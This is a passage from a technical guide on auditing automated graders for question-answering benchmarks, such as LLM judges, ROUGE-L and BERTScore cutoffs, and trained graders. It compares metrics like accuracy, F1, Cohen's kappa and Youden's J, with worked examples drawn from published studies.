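Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a score perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers, its curve passes through the top left corner, where the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 0%. An uninformative score produces a curve along the diagonal.

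The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, the correct answer scores higher in 4 of the 8 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Yet a cutoff of 1.00 accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones, which is better than guessing. The AUROC summarises all cutoffs, but a benchmark uses only one, so an auditor should report the TPR and FPR at that cutoff even when the AUROC is available.

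Wang and colleagues set the cutoff for BERTScore at 0.5, calling it "the most natural choice". Badshah and Sajjad used the same cutoff but acknowledged that it is arbitrary. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so 0.5 isn't the midpoint. Wang and colleagues also put the question in front of both the reference and the answer before comparing them, so even a wrong answer had many words in common with the reference text. This makes a cutoff of 0.5 more lenient than it would be for the answers alone.

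Badshah and Sajjad's results show that a fixed cutoff can overstate accuracy in one setting and slightly understate it in another. With a BERTScore cutoff of 0.5, the grader accepted 80% of GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, although only 54% were correct. It accepted 62% of Llama 3.1 70B's NQ-Open answers, when 66% were correct.

A default cutoff of 0.5 can also make a score look useless. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied it to BLEURT, a similarity measure trained on human ratings. BLEURT's verdicts were right for only 15% of answers on an easy multiple-choice test and 80% on a very hard mathematics test. A grader that rejects nearly everything would produce this pattern, since most answers to the easy test were correct and most answers to the hard one were wrong. A lower cutoff might have given much better results.

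The best-documented example of a sensitive cutoff is ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the series has L words, the answer n and the reference m, then in its usual form

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

Ilia and Aziz sorted graders by F1 into good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, two LLM judges and ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1 were in the good group, while ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3 was in the medium group.

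The formula suggests why. An answer that contains the whole reference has L = m, so it passes a cutoff c only if n is at most 2m/c − m. The cutoff therefore limits how long a correct answer may be:

| Words in the reference | Longest accepted answer at 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 words | 5 words | 3 words | 1 word |
| 2 | 38 words | 11 words | 6 words | 3 words |
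| 3 | 57 words | 17 words | 9 words | 5 words |

With a cutoff of 0.3, a six-word sentence is always marked wrong when the reference answer is one word, even if the sentence contains that word. With a cutoff of 0.1, most full sentences pass, but so do many wrong ones. If the reference is "The Beatles", the answer "The song was recorded by the Rolling Stones" scores 0.2 because it contains "the". F1 gives no credit for rejecting such answers, so it may make the lower cutoff look better than it is.

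Published cutoffs vary widely. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and list ROUGE cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Of the 61 that used an automated grader, only 14 checked it against human labels. Copying a cutoff from an earlier paper is therefore risky, particularly if that paper's models wrote shorter or longer answers than the ones being graded.

It is better to choose the cutoff using labelled data, but not the data used to report the rates. Suppose an auditor tries ten graders that all have a true FPR of 10%, each on 50 wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured FPRs will average about 4% by chance. Choosing among cutoffs on the reporting data also understates the FPR, though usually by less, because neighbouring cutoffs make many of the same errors.

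The auditor can avoid this by splitting the labelled set in two by question, so that all answers to one question stay together. The auditor then chooses the cutoff on one part, for instance by finding the largest gap between TPR and FPR, and measures the rates to report on the other. The same precaution applies to choosing among prompts or judge models.

### What goes into a judge's prompt

A judge's prompt contains the question, the references and the answer to be graded, and usually an instruction and a required output format. Badshah and Sajjad also gave the judge a role, "a helpful assistant acting as an impartial judge". Judges are much less reliable on these benchmarks without the reference.

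The judge's prompt should state the same rules the annotators followed. If annotators rejected "December" when the reference was "December 20", but the prompt does not mention partial answers, the judge may accept it, and the audit will count that as a grading error. Wang and colleagues asked the judge only whether the answer was correct according to the question and references. Ilia and Aziz also told the judge that an answer counts as correct if it means the same as one of the references. Neither prompt covers partial answers or false extra details, so a judge may well grade such answers differently than the annotators did.

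Stricter instructions work somewhat like a higher cutoff and will probably lower both the TPR and the FPR. Each prompt gives a single point on the ROC graph. To get a whole curve, the auditor can vary the cutoff on the probability that the judge assigns to "True" as opposed to "False", if the model provides it.

Turning a grade into a verdict also requires a cutoff. JudgeLM, a family of models trained as judges, returns scores from 1 to 10, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted anything above 5 as "correct". On HotpotQA, the resulting verdicts agreed with the labels for only 31% to 42% of answers, below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

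When a question had several references, Badshah and Sajjad put all of them into the prompt as a comma-separated list, and Wang and colleagues separated them with slashes. Commas are a poor choice for references such as "Tulsa, Oklahoma" or "July 4, 1960", because it becomes unclear where one reference ends and the next begins. Putting each reference on its own line avoids this. The prompt should also say that matching any one of them is enough, especially for AmbigQA, whose references cover several readings of a question.

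Badshah and Sajjad report that long lists of reference answers confused their judges, most noticeably on TriviaQA. The judge can instead compare the answer with one reference at a time and accept it if any comparison succeeds, but each comparison adds another chance of accepting a wrong answer. With 14 references, grading would take 14 times as many calls, and an independent 1% risk per comparison would raise the FPR to 13%.

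### Explanations, examples and reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested five versions of a prompt in 2023 on their NQ-Open answers, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the human labels for each answering model:

| Prompt | Search-based system | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, yes or no only | 93.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 69.5 |
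| Ignore background information | 93.9 | 82.9 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 65.7 |
| Give reasons | 89.6 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 64.3 | 55.6 |
| Think step by step | 90.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| Four worked examples | 93.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 75.3 |

On Bing Chat's long answers, the judge's accuracy varied by 25 points depending on the prompt. Prompting it to think step by step helped most on these answers but lowered its accuracy on the search-based system's short answers, so an auditor who had tested prompts only on short answers would have picked the wrong one for chat models. The judge is now outdated, but these results are a good reason to test prompts on the kind of answer the benchmark will produce.

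Asking for reasons lowered accuracy for every answering model in that study. Badshah and Sajjad found the opposite when a later version of GPT-3.5 judged answers from Mistral 7B. When they stopped asking for an explanation, Cohen's kappa against the human labels dropped from 0.95 to 0.72, and 13% of verdicts changed when they repeated the evaluation. If 40% of the answers are correct, as with Mistral's answers to HotpotQA, that drop means the grader's errors rise from about 2 per 100 answers to about 13.

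It is unclear why explanations should matter so much. In another of their tests, it made no significant difference whether the judge gave its reasons before or after the verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have improved it. Something else about the shorter prompt may have caused the drop. The baseline is also unusually high, since the same judge's kappa on Mistral's answers was between 0.73 and 0.90 across the four benchmarks in the main experiment. The result shows that a small change of prompt can greatly lower a judge's kappa, but it does not establish that explanations generally help.

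Adding three worked examples raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, by 2%, but it also made the judge more rigid. On HotpotQA, the judge tended to copy the examples' structure even when a question called for different reasoning.

More recently, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 judges of many sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Each judge graded answers once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning did not improve accuracy, and judges larger than about 10 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate. Long reasoning may therefore be unnecessary for grading short answers against a reference.

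However, the labels in this experiment came from another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, run without reasoning. If a judge used reasoning to correct one of Nemotron's mistakes, its verdict would be scored as an error. The finding also covers only fairly small open models. Running a stronger reasoning model with and without reasoning on a few hundred human-labelled answers would test the finding at little expense.

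### From the judge's text to a verdict

Even when the judge is told to answer "True" or "False", some replies will contain neither word, or both. The code that reads the replies can introduce its own errors. For example, a search for "correct" will also match "incorrect". If the judge writes an explanation, it may contain both verdict words, so the code should read the verdict from a fixed place, such as a separate last line.

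The auditor also needs a rule for replies that remain unreadable. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% on the replies that the program can read, and 4% of its replies are unreadable for correct and wrong answers alike. Counting those as rejections gives a TPR of 91.2% and an FPR of 4.8%. Dropping them keeps both rates the same but leaves some answers without a grade. The audit should follow the benchmark's rule and report the share of unreadable replies. Rerunning the judge on those answers is also reasonable if the benchmark run does the same.

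Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it choose the most likely next word, but the output can still vary between runs. Badshah and Sajjad had GPT-3.5 grade 100 HotpotQA answers five times and explain its verdicts. The explanations varied, but every verdict stayed the same. Verdicts were much less stable with the prompt that didn't ask for explanations, so it makes sense to repeat part of any audit and report how many verdicts change. Taking the majority verdict of several runs removes some of this noise, but it won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

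Judges accessed through a company's service can also change between the audit and the benchmark run. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024) point out in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* that such changes make results hard to reproduce. An open model with saved weights avoids the problem. Otherwise, the auditor should record the exact model version and date, and repeat the audit when the version changes.

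### Small trained graders

Grading millions of answers with an LLM judge is expensive. A much smaller model trained specifically for grading can do the job. BERT-as-a-Judge, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released in April 2026, is built on EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter model that processes text but does not generate it. The grader takes the question, the answer and the reference, and returns a probability that the answer is correct.

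The training data consists of about a million such triplets, drawn from the answers of 36 models to seven benchmarks, including HotpotQA. Nemotron labeled them. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations on a random sample and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time on average. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time, and the trained grader takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on an ordinary laptop.

The table shows how often each grader agreed with Nemotron's labels on the reading-comprehension datasets. The small grader was trained on HotpotQA and SQuAD but not on CoQA or DROP.

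| Grader | HotpotQA | SQuAD v2 | CoQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and word overlap | 75.6% | 72.3% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B as judge | 86.3% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B as judge | 89.6% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 90.8% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

It beats word overlap everywhere and does about as well as judges some 60 times its size. Its lead over the LLM judges is harder to interpret because it was both trained and tested on Nemotron's labels. Some of that lead may come from learning Nemotron's labeling patterns, and it did worse than Gemma on the two datasets that were not in its training data. The figures are also accuracies, which combine false positives and false negatives.

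In the same study, accuracy hardly changed across a broad range of cutoffs, which suggests that most answers get a probability close to 0 or 1. Removing the question from the input lowered accuracy on reading comprehension from 89.2% to 84.2%. On free-form answers, a version trained only on answers in the "Final answer:" format reached 84.3%, while one trained on free-form answers reached 91.6%, so the second is the better choice for a benchmark that lets models answer freely.

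Using the trained grader only when extraction fails saves computation but improves accuracy only slightly, because most errors occur after the code has extracted an answer. On reading comprehension, this combination reached 75.2%, compared with 73.0% for extraction alone. In *QAEval*, Yue, Mao and colleagues also combine rules with trained models, using one dataset to train models to extract short answers and another to train them to score.

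### Voting and arbitration

Majority voting works for judges much as it does for annotators. Suppose that three judges each have an FPR of 10% and make their errors independently. The majority accepts a wrong answer if exactly two judges accept it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or if all three do, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%. The FPR therefore falls to 2.8%. If each judge also has a TPR of 90%, the number of votes required acts as a cutoff:

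| Votes needed to accept | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% |

But judges share some of their errors, as annotators do, partly because they were trained on similar text. Suppose all three judges accept the same 8% of wrong answers, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring its FPR to 10%. The majority vote then has an FPR of 8.1%, only slightly better than a single judge. An auditor can check for shared errors by counting how often two judges accept the same wrong answer. If each has an FPR of 10% and their errors are independent, both should accept about 1 in 100 wrong answers. If both accept 7 in 100, voting is unlikely to help much.

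Verga and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tried to reduce shared errors by choosing judges from different developers. Their panel of Command R, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku decided question-answering verdicts by majority vote. Across six datasets, which also included other tasks, panels of smaller models outperformed a single large judge overall and cost less than a seventh as much. Badshah and Sajjad, in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, also found that combining judges made verdicts more accurate, especially on tasks where a single model may struggle.

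In a majority vote of three judges, the third cannot change the outcome if the first two agree. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad therefore used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two judges and called GPT-3.5 only when those two models disagreed. In *CLEV*, Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad describe the same scheme under a new name.

GPT-3.5 settled 1,318 of 7,500 cases, or 18%. The share ranged from 5% for Mixtral's answers on HotpotQA to 44% for GPT-3.5's answers on FreshQA. Calling the third judge only for these cases saved 82% of its calls, but only 27% of all calls, because the first two judges still graded every answer. The arbitration cost $0.59. At the same price per call, running GPT-3.5 on every answer would have cost about $3.40. The scheme saves a lot of money only if the third judge is much more expensive than the other two.

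Arbitrated verdicts had a kappa of 0.91 to 0.99 on AmbigQA, HotpotQA and NQ-Open, and 0.68 to 0.85 on TriviaQA. For Llama's 300 answers to NQ-Open, the published scores imply that Llama made 23 errors as a judge and Mistral made 35. They disagreed on 54 answers, so both were wrong on only 2, close to the 3 or so expected if their errors were independent. Arbitration could improve on either judge because they shared so few errors, and the final verdicts contained only about 10.

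A stronger single judge did worse than arbitration on TriviaQA. When grading GPT-3.5's answers, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for arbitration. Using DeepSeek as the third judge raised arbitration's score to 0.91. These are all older models, and current judges may share more of their errors, because the cases they still get wrong are more likely to involve bad references or ambiguous questions.

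One comparison in the study casts some doubt on the exact scores. Badshah and Sajjad also ran a majority vote with the same three judges, which should give the same verdicts as arbitration. On Mixtral's TriviaQA answers, kappa was 0.90 for the majority vote and 0.76 for arbitration. They suggest that the first two judges and the arbitrator sometimes all made errors, but the same errors would have carried into the majority vote. Differences between runs or a bookkeeping mistake seem more likely to explain the gap, so small differences between methods in these results are probably not meaningful.

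Running all three judges on every labelled answer is worthwhile for the audit, even if the benchmark will use arbitration. With only a few hundred answers, the extra cost is small. The auditor can then calculate each judge's TPR and FPR, count the errors they share, and compare the voting rules. Under arbitration alone, the third judge grades only disputed answers, so any mistake the first two share goes unchecked.

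## Computing the rates, and what accuracy, F1 and kappa hide

Once every answer has a gold label and a verdict, the auditor counts the answers in each cell of the two-by-two table and computes the TPR and FPR from those counts. Many papers report only accuracy, F1 or Cohen's kappa, but two graders with the same score on any of these can make very different mistakes.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the gold labels. Correct answers make up a share b of the set (the base rate), and the grader gets a fraction of them right equal to its TPR. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − b, and there the fraction is the true negative rate, TNR. Adding the two parts gives

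accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × TNR

A grader's accuracy is an average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, weighted by how often the answering model is correct. If the model answers 95% of questions correctly, the grader's accuracy on incorrect answers gets only 5% of the weight.

Suppose an auditor tests three graders on 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, and each makes 10 errors. The strict grader rejects 10 correct answers, the lenient grader accepts 10 wrong answers, and the mixed grader rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones.

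| | Strict | Lenient | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| False negatives | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| False positives | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| True negatives | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Benchmark score (true score 80) | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| TPR | 87.5% | 100% | 94% |
| FPR | 0% | 50% | 25% |

All three graders are 90% accurate, but their benchmark scores span 20 points. The mixed grader's score is exactly right even though it accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. For a weaker model with 20 correct and 80 wrong answers, the same error rates would give a score of about 39 instead of 20.

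Accuracy limits how far a grader's score can be from the human score. The grader's score is too high by the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, which can't exceed the total number of errors. A grader with 90% accuracy is therefore at most 10 points off on the answers it was checked on. Thakur and colleagues write that judges with more than 90% agreement may be more than 10 points from the human score. That is impossible if both figures describe the same answers, so the agreement was probably an average over several answering models.

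Average agreement can hide large errors on individual models. As a judge, Llama 3 8B agreed with humans on well over 80% of answers across nine models. But it marked 82.75% of Llama 2 13B Chat's answers correct, while humans marked only 56.5% correct, so it must have misjudged at least 26% of that model's answers.

### Precision and F1

Precision is useful to someone who wants to reuse the accepted answers, for example as training data, but it varies with the base rate much more than accuracy does. Here is a grader with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30%, applied to three answering models:

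| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 97% | 0.96 |
| 60% | 85.0% | 83% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 77.5% | 58% | 0.72 |

A precision of 97% measured on a strong model's answers is therefore no evidence that the grader is strict.

F1 over whole answers, the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR, simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 penalises both false positives and false negatives, which neither precision nor the TPR does alone, but it ignores true negatives. In the example above, F1 is 0.933 for the strict grader, 0.938 for the mixed one and 0.941 for the lenient one. The lenient grader scores highest although it accepts half of the wrong answers. At a base rate of b, a grader that accepts everything has an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.89 when b is 80% and 0.97 when b is 95%.

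F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If "incorrect" is the positive class, the order reverses, with 0.80 for the strict grader, 0.75 for the mixed one and 0.67 for the lenient one. Macro-F1 avoids this choice by averaging the two versions:

macro-F1 = TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

A grader that accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of at most 0.5. But macro-F1 still varies with the base rate, and it doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

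### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

Chance-corrected measures compare a grader's accuracy with what it would achieve if its verdicts had nothing to do with the answers. Let a be the accuracy, h the human score (the share of answers with the gold label "correct", and so the base rate of the labelled set), and e the grader's score. A grader that accepted a share e of answers at random would agree with the labels at a rate of

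chance agreement = h × e + (1 − h) × (1 − e)

Cohen's kappa then has the same form as for two annotators:

kappa = (a − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the lenient grader, h is 0.8 and e is 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and kappa is 0.16/0.26, or 0.62. A grader that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0.

Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their study and then replaced it with Scott's pi. They object that kappa calculates chance agreement from each side's own share of "correct" verdicts. If the grader accepts more answers than the humans do, kappa takes this difference as given, although an audit should measure it. Scott's pi assumes that both sides have the same underlying share q, the average of h and e, so its chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)².

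The objection is sound but makes little difference in practice. Chance agreement under pi is higher than under kappa by (h − e)²/2, which is only 0.005 when the scores differ by 10 points. The same study's appendix on metrics labels kappa's chance term Scott's pi, so a reader can't be sure which one the study calculated, though the choice hardly matters for a good grader.

The table compares these measures for the three graders and for a fourth that accepts every answer. It also includes balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which combine the TPR and FPR directly.

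| | Strict | Lenient | Mixed | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Scott's pi | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Kappa can distinguish between graders when accuracy and F1 cannot. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa rather than F1 on the grounds that kappa is robust to class imbalance. The study compares LLM judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, where mostly negative verdicts were expected. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

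### The kappa paradox

The kappa paradox, in which agreement is high but kappa is low, affects graders as well as annotators. Consider a good grader with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Its accuracy is 95% at any base rate, but its kappa is not constant:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
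| 99% | 95% | 93% | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

At a base rate of 99%, chance agreement is only 7 percentage points below perfect agreement, and the grader's 5% error rate accounts for most of that gap. Small changes in the counts can therefore change kappa a lot. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, kappa for one quality rating was −0.11, even though the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

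*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa, because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 for the human annotators. PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is 2a − 1 when there are two labels. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), which becomes small when one label dominates.

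These replacements are poor choices for auditing a grader. At a base rate of 95%, compare the good grader with one that accepts everything:

| | TPR 95%, FPR 5% | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.942 | 0.947 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Accuracy and PABAK do not distinguish the two graders, and F1 and AC1 are slightly higher for the useless one, but its kappa is low. A low kappa on a skewed benchmark may be an artefact, or it may correctly indicate that the grader accepts almost anything. An auditor who dismisses it as "the paradox" will miss the second case, but can distinguish the two by checking the FPR.

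The drop in kappa also reflects how unreliable the good grader's rejections become at high base rates, even though it can still tell correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. At a base rate of 95%, half of the answers it rejects are actually correct, and at 99% about five in six are.

Badshah and Sajjad responded to low kappas on TriviaQA by also reporting macro-F1, because it gives both classes equal weight. But macro-F1 falls too, as the table of base rates shows, and it looks less alarming than kappa mainly because its scale is different. When a grader makes as many false positives as false negatives, macro-F1 is exactly (1 + kappa)/2, and in their results it is usually close to that. With DeepSeek-V3 judging Llama's answers, kappa was 0.46 and macro-F1 was 0.73 on TriviaQA, and they were 0.90 and 0.95 on AmbigQA.

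A large gap between agreement and kappa is easy to misread too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which imply a chance agreement of 69%. Balanced labels make chance agreement as low as possible, 50% when there are two labels, so Gemini's labels must have been quite uneven. The paper mistakenly attributes the gap to balanced labels, which it says raise chance agreement.

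Reporting both raw agreement and kappa is better than choosing one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports them side by side so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from an effect of skewed labels. When gold labels are available, the TPR and FPR distinguish the two more directly.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each:

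balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Youden's J carries the same information on a different scale:

J = TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts carry no information, whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin. Neither measure depends on the base rate, apart from sampling error.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using these measures to choose LLM judges. They want a measure that stays the same when the mix of labels changes, doesn't depend on which class is "positive", and covers both kinds of error. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 each fail at least one of these tests. They reject kappa and Scott's pi because these measure consistency between two raters, whereas an audit compares a judge with labels assumed to be true.

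Their main argument concerns what happens when a judge compares two models. If a model's true score is x, the judge will on average report

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

When the true score rises by 10 points, the reported score rises by 10 × (TPR − FPR), or 10 × J. A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore shrinks any true gap between two models to 60% of its size. This assumes the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge may be false if a judge favours answers from related models.

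In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of 1,000 chatbot replies violate a safety policy. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless replies. Judge B finds 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (90% against 85%), F1 and macro-F1, but Judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). In a simulation of 100,000 choices between three judges, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of five models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

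The argument is good, but the simulation probably exaggerates the advantage. It draws every judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges are worse than a coin flip, which is rare among the real LLM judges an auditor would choose between.

J also doesn't account for random noise. In a second example, 20% of replies are violations. Judge A finds a quarter of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless replies, while Judge B finds a fifth and wrongly flags none. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because its J is 0.225 and Judge B's is 0.20. But the number of replies needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to y(1 − y)/J², where y is the share of replies that the judge flags. Since y is 7% for Judge A and 4% for Judge B, Judge B is the better choice for detecting such a difference, and Judge A would need about a third more replies.

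J can also be read as the share of answers that a judge grades without guessing. Thakur and colleagues model a judge as always giving the right verdict on that share and guessing on the rest, marking each of those "correct" with some fixed probability. In their model, the share equals TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J, though they don't use the name. Across their judges, it ranged from 0.38 for Gemma 2B to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 70B and had a correlation of 0.98 with Scott's pi.

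J doesn't show whether a grader tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. A grader with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0% has the same J as one with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 40%. Like the FPR, J is also noisy when there are few wrong answers. J is a reasonable way to choose between graders, but Collot and colleagues themselves advise inspecting the full table as well.

### Cell shares that look like rates

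Many papers report each cell of the two-by-two table as a share of all answers, and reading these shares as rates can be badly misleading. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong and the false positive cell is 3%, the grader's FPR is 3/5, or 60%.

Badshah and Sajjad report their results this way and compare contains match's true positive cells across datasets. They call the TriviaQA figures, 61.7% to 74.3%, impressive compared with 23.0% to 34.3% on HotpotQA. But a true positive cell can't be larger than the base rate, which was much lower on HotpotQA. The lowest figure in each range comes from Mistral 7B's answers, of which 83.7% were correct on TriviaQA and 40.0% on HotpotQA. Dividing by these base rates gives TPRs of 74% and 58%. Contains match did work better on TriviaQA, but for Mistral 7B's answers the TPRs differ by a factor of about 1.3, while the cells differ by a factor of almost three.

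Some papers use "true positive rate" for a share of all answers, not just of the correct ones. Thakur and colleagues do this in the appendix where they model guessing, as do Ilia and Aziz in their Bayesian model. A reader can tell which figures a paper has printed by adding them up. If the true positive and false negative figures sum to 100%, they are rates. If all four figures sum to 100%, they are shares of all answers, and the true positive and false negative shares sum to the base rate.

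### Rebuilding the table from published figures

Papers that never print the four counts often give enough information to recover them. The usual ingredients are the human score h, the grader's score e and the accuracy a, all measured on the same answers and written as fractions. With the cells as shares of all answers,

h = TP + FN

e = TP + FP

a = TP + TN

Adding the first two lines gives h + e = 2TP + FN + FP. The last two terms are the grader's errors, which make up 1 − a of all answers. Therefore h + e = 2TP + 1 − a, and

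TP = (a − 1 + h + e) / 2

The other cells are FN = h − TP, FP = e − TP and TN = a − TP. The TPR is TP/h, and the FPR is FP/(1 − h).

For the lenient grader, h is 0.8, e is 0.9 and a is 0.9, so TP is (0.9 − 1 + 0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. FN is then 0 and FP is 0.1, so the FPR is 0.1/0.2 = 50%.

If a paper reports kappa instead of accuracy, its definition can be turned around. Chance agreement depends only on h and e, so

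a = chance agreement + kappa × (1 − chance agreement)

The lenient grader's chance agreement is 0.74 and its unrounded kappa is 0.6154, so a is 0.74 + 0.6154 × 0.26 = 0.90. The same formula works for Scott's pi with pi's own chance term. Other measures give TP directly:

| Reported besides h and e | True positive share |
|---|---|
| TPR (recall) | TPR × h |
| Precision | precision × e |
| F1 | F1 × (h + e) / 2 |
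| Macro-F1 (M) | (h + e) × [(2 − h − e) × M − 1 + h + e] / 2 |

Rounding limits how exact the result can be. When the counts behind h and e are known, an error in a produces half that error in TP. On 300 answers, an accuracy rounded to the nearest whole percent leaves TP uncertain by about 0.75 of an answer. This barely affects the TPR, but it matters for an FPR based on only a few wrong answers. Converting the figures to whole numbers of answers helps catch errors, because the number of agreements plus the two scores minus the total must equal twice the number of true positives. If the result is odd, at least one of the figures is wrong.

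Another check is that no cell of the confusion matrix can be negative. Badshah and Sajjad report both kappa and macro-F1 for DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on Mistral's TriviaQA answers. The printed macro-F1 of 0.925 would require the judge to have accepted about 235 correct answers, but it accepted only 234 answers in total. The kappa of 0.754 does give a possible matrix, and the macro-F1 calculated from it is 0.876, so 0.925 is almost certainly a misprint.

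The method fails if the human score comes from a labelled sample and the grader's score from the whole benchmark. It also fails on averages over several models, because an average kappa generally differs from the kappa of the pooled answers. If a study reports all three figures for each model and dataset, readers can rebuild each table, as a later section does for published studies.

### What to report

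Readers shouldn't need to rebuild anything. An audit report should include:

- The four counts for each answering model and dataset, as numbers of answers rather than percentages.
- The TPR and FPR with confidence intervals, and the numbers of correct and wrong answers behind them.
- The human score and the grader's score on the same answers.
- Which class is positive, and the formula for any summary figure, including whether F1 is macro-averaged.
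- How the answers were sampled, and how annotators labelled them and resolved disagreements.
- The grader's full configuration, including the prompt, cutoff, model version and treatment of unreadable replies.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *AMA-Bench*. Their benchmark tests memory by asking questions about long records of an AI agent's actions, and a Qwen3-32B judge grades the free-form answers. They checked the judge on 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, 50 from each of six kinds of task. At least two people labelled each answer with the reference in view, and a third settled disagreements.

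| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| Truly incorrect | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Total | 197 | 103 | 300 |

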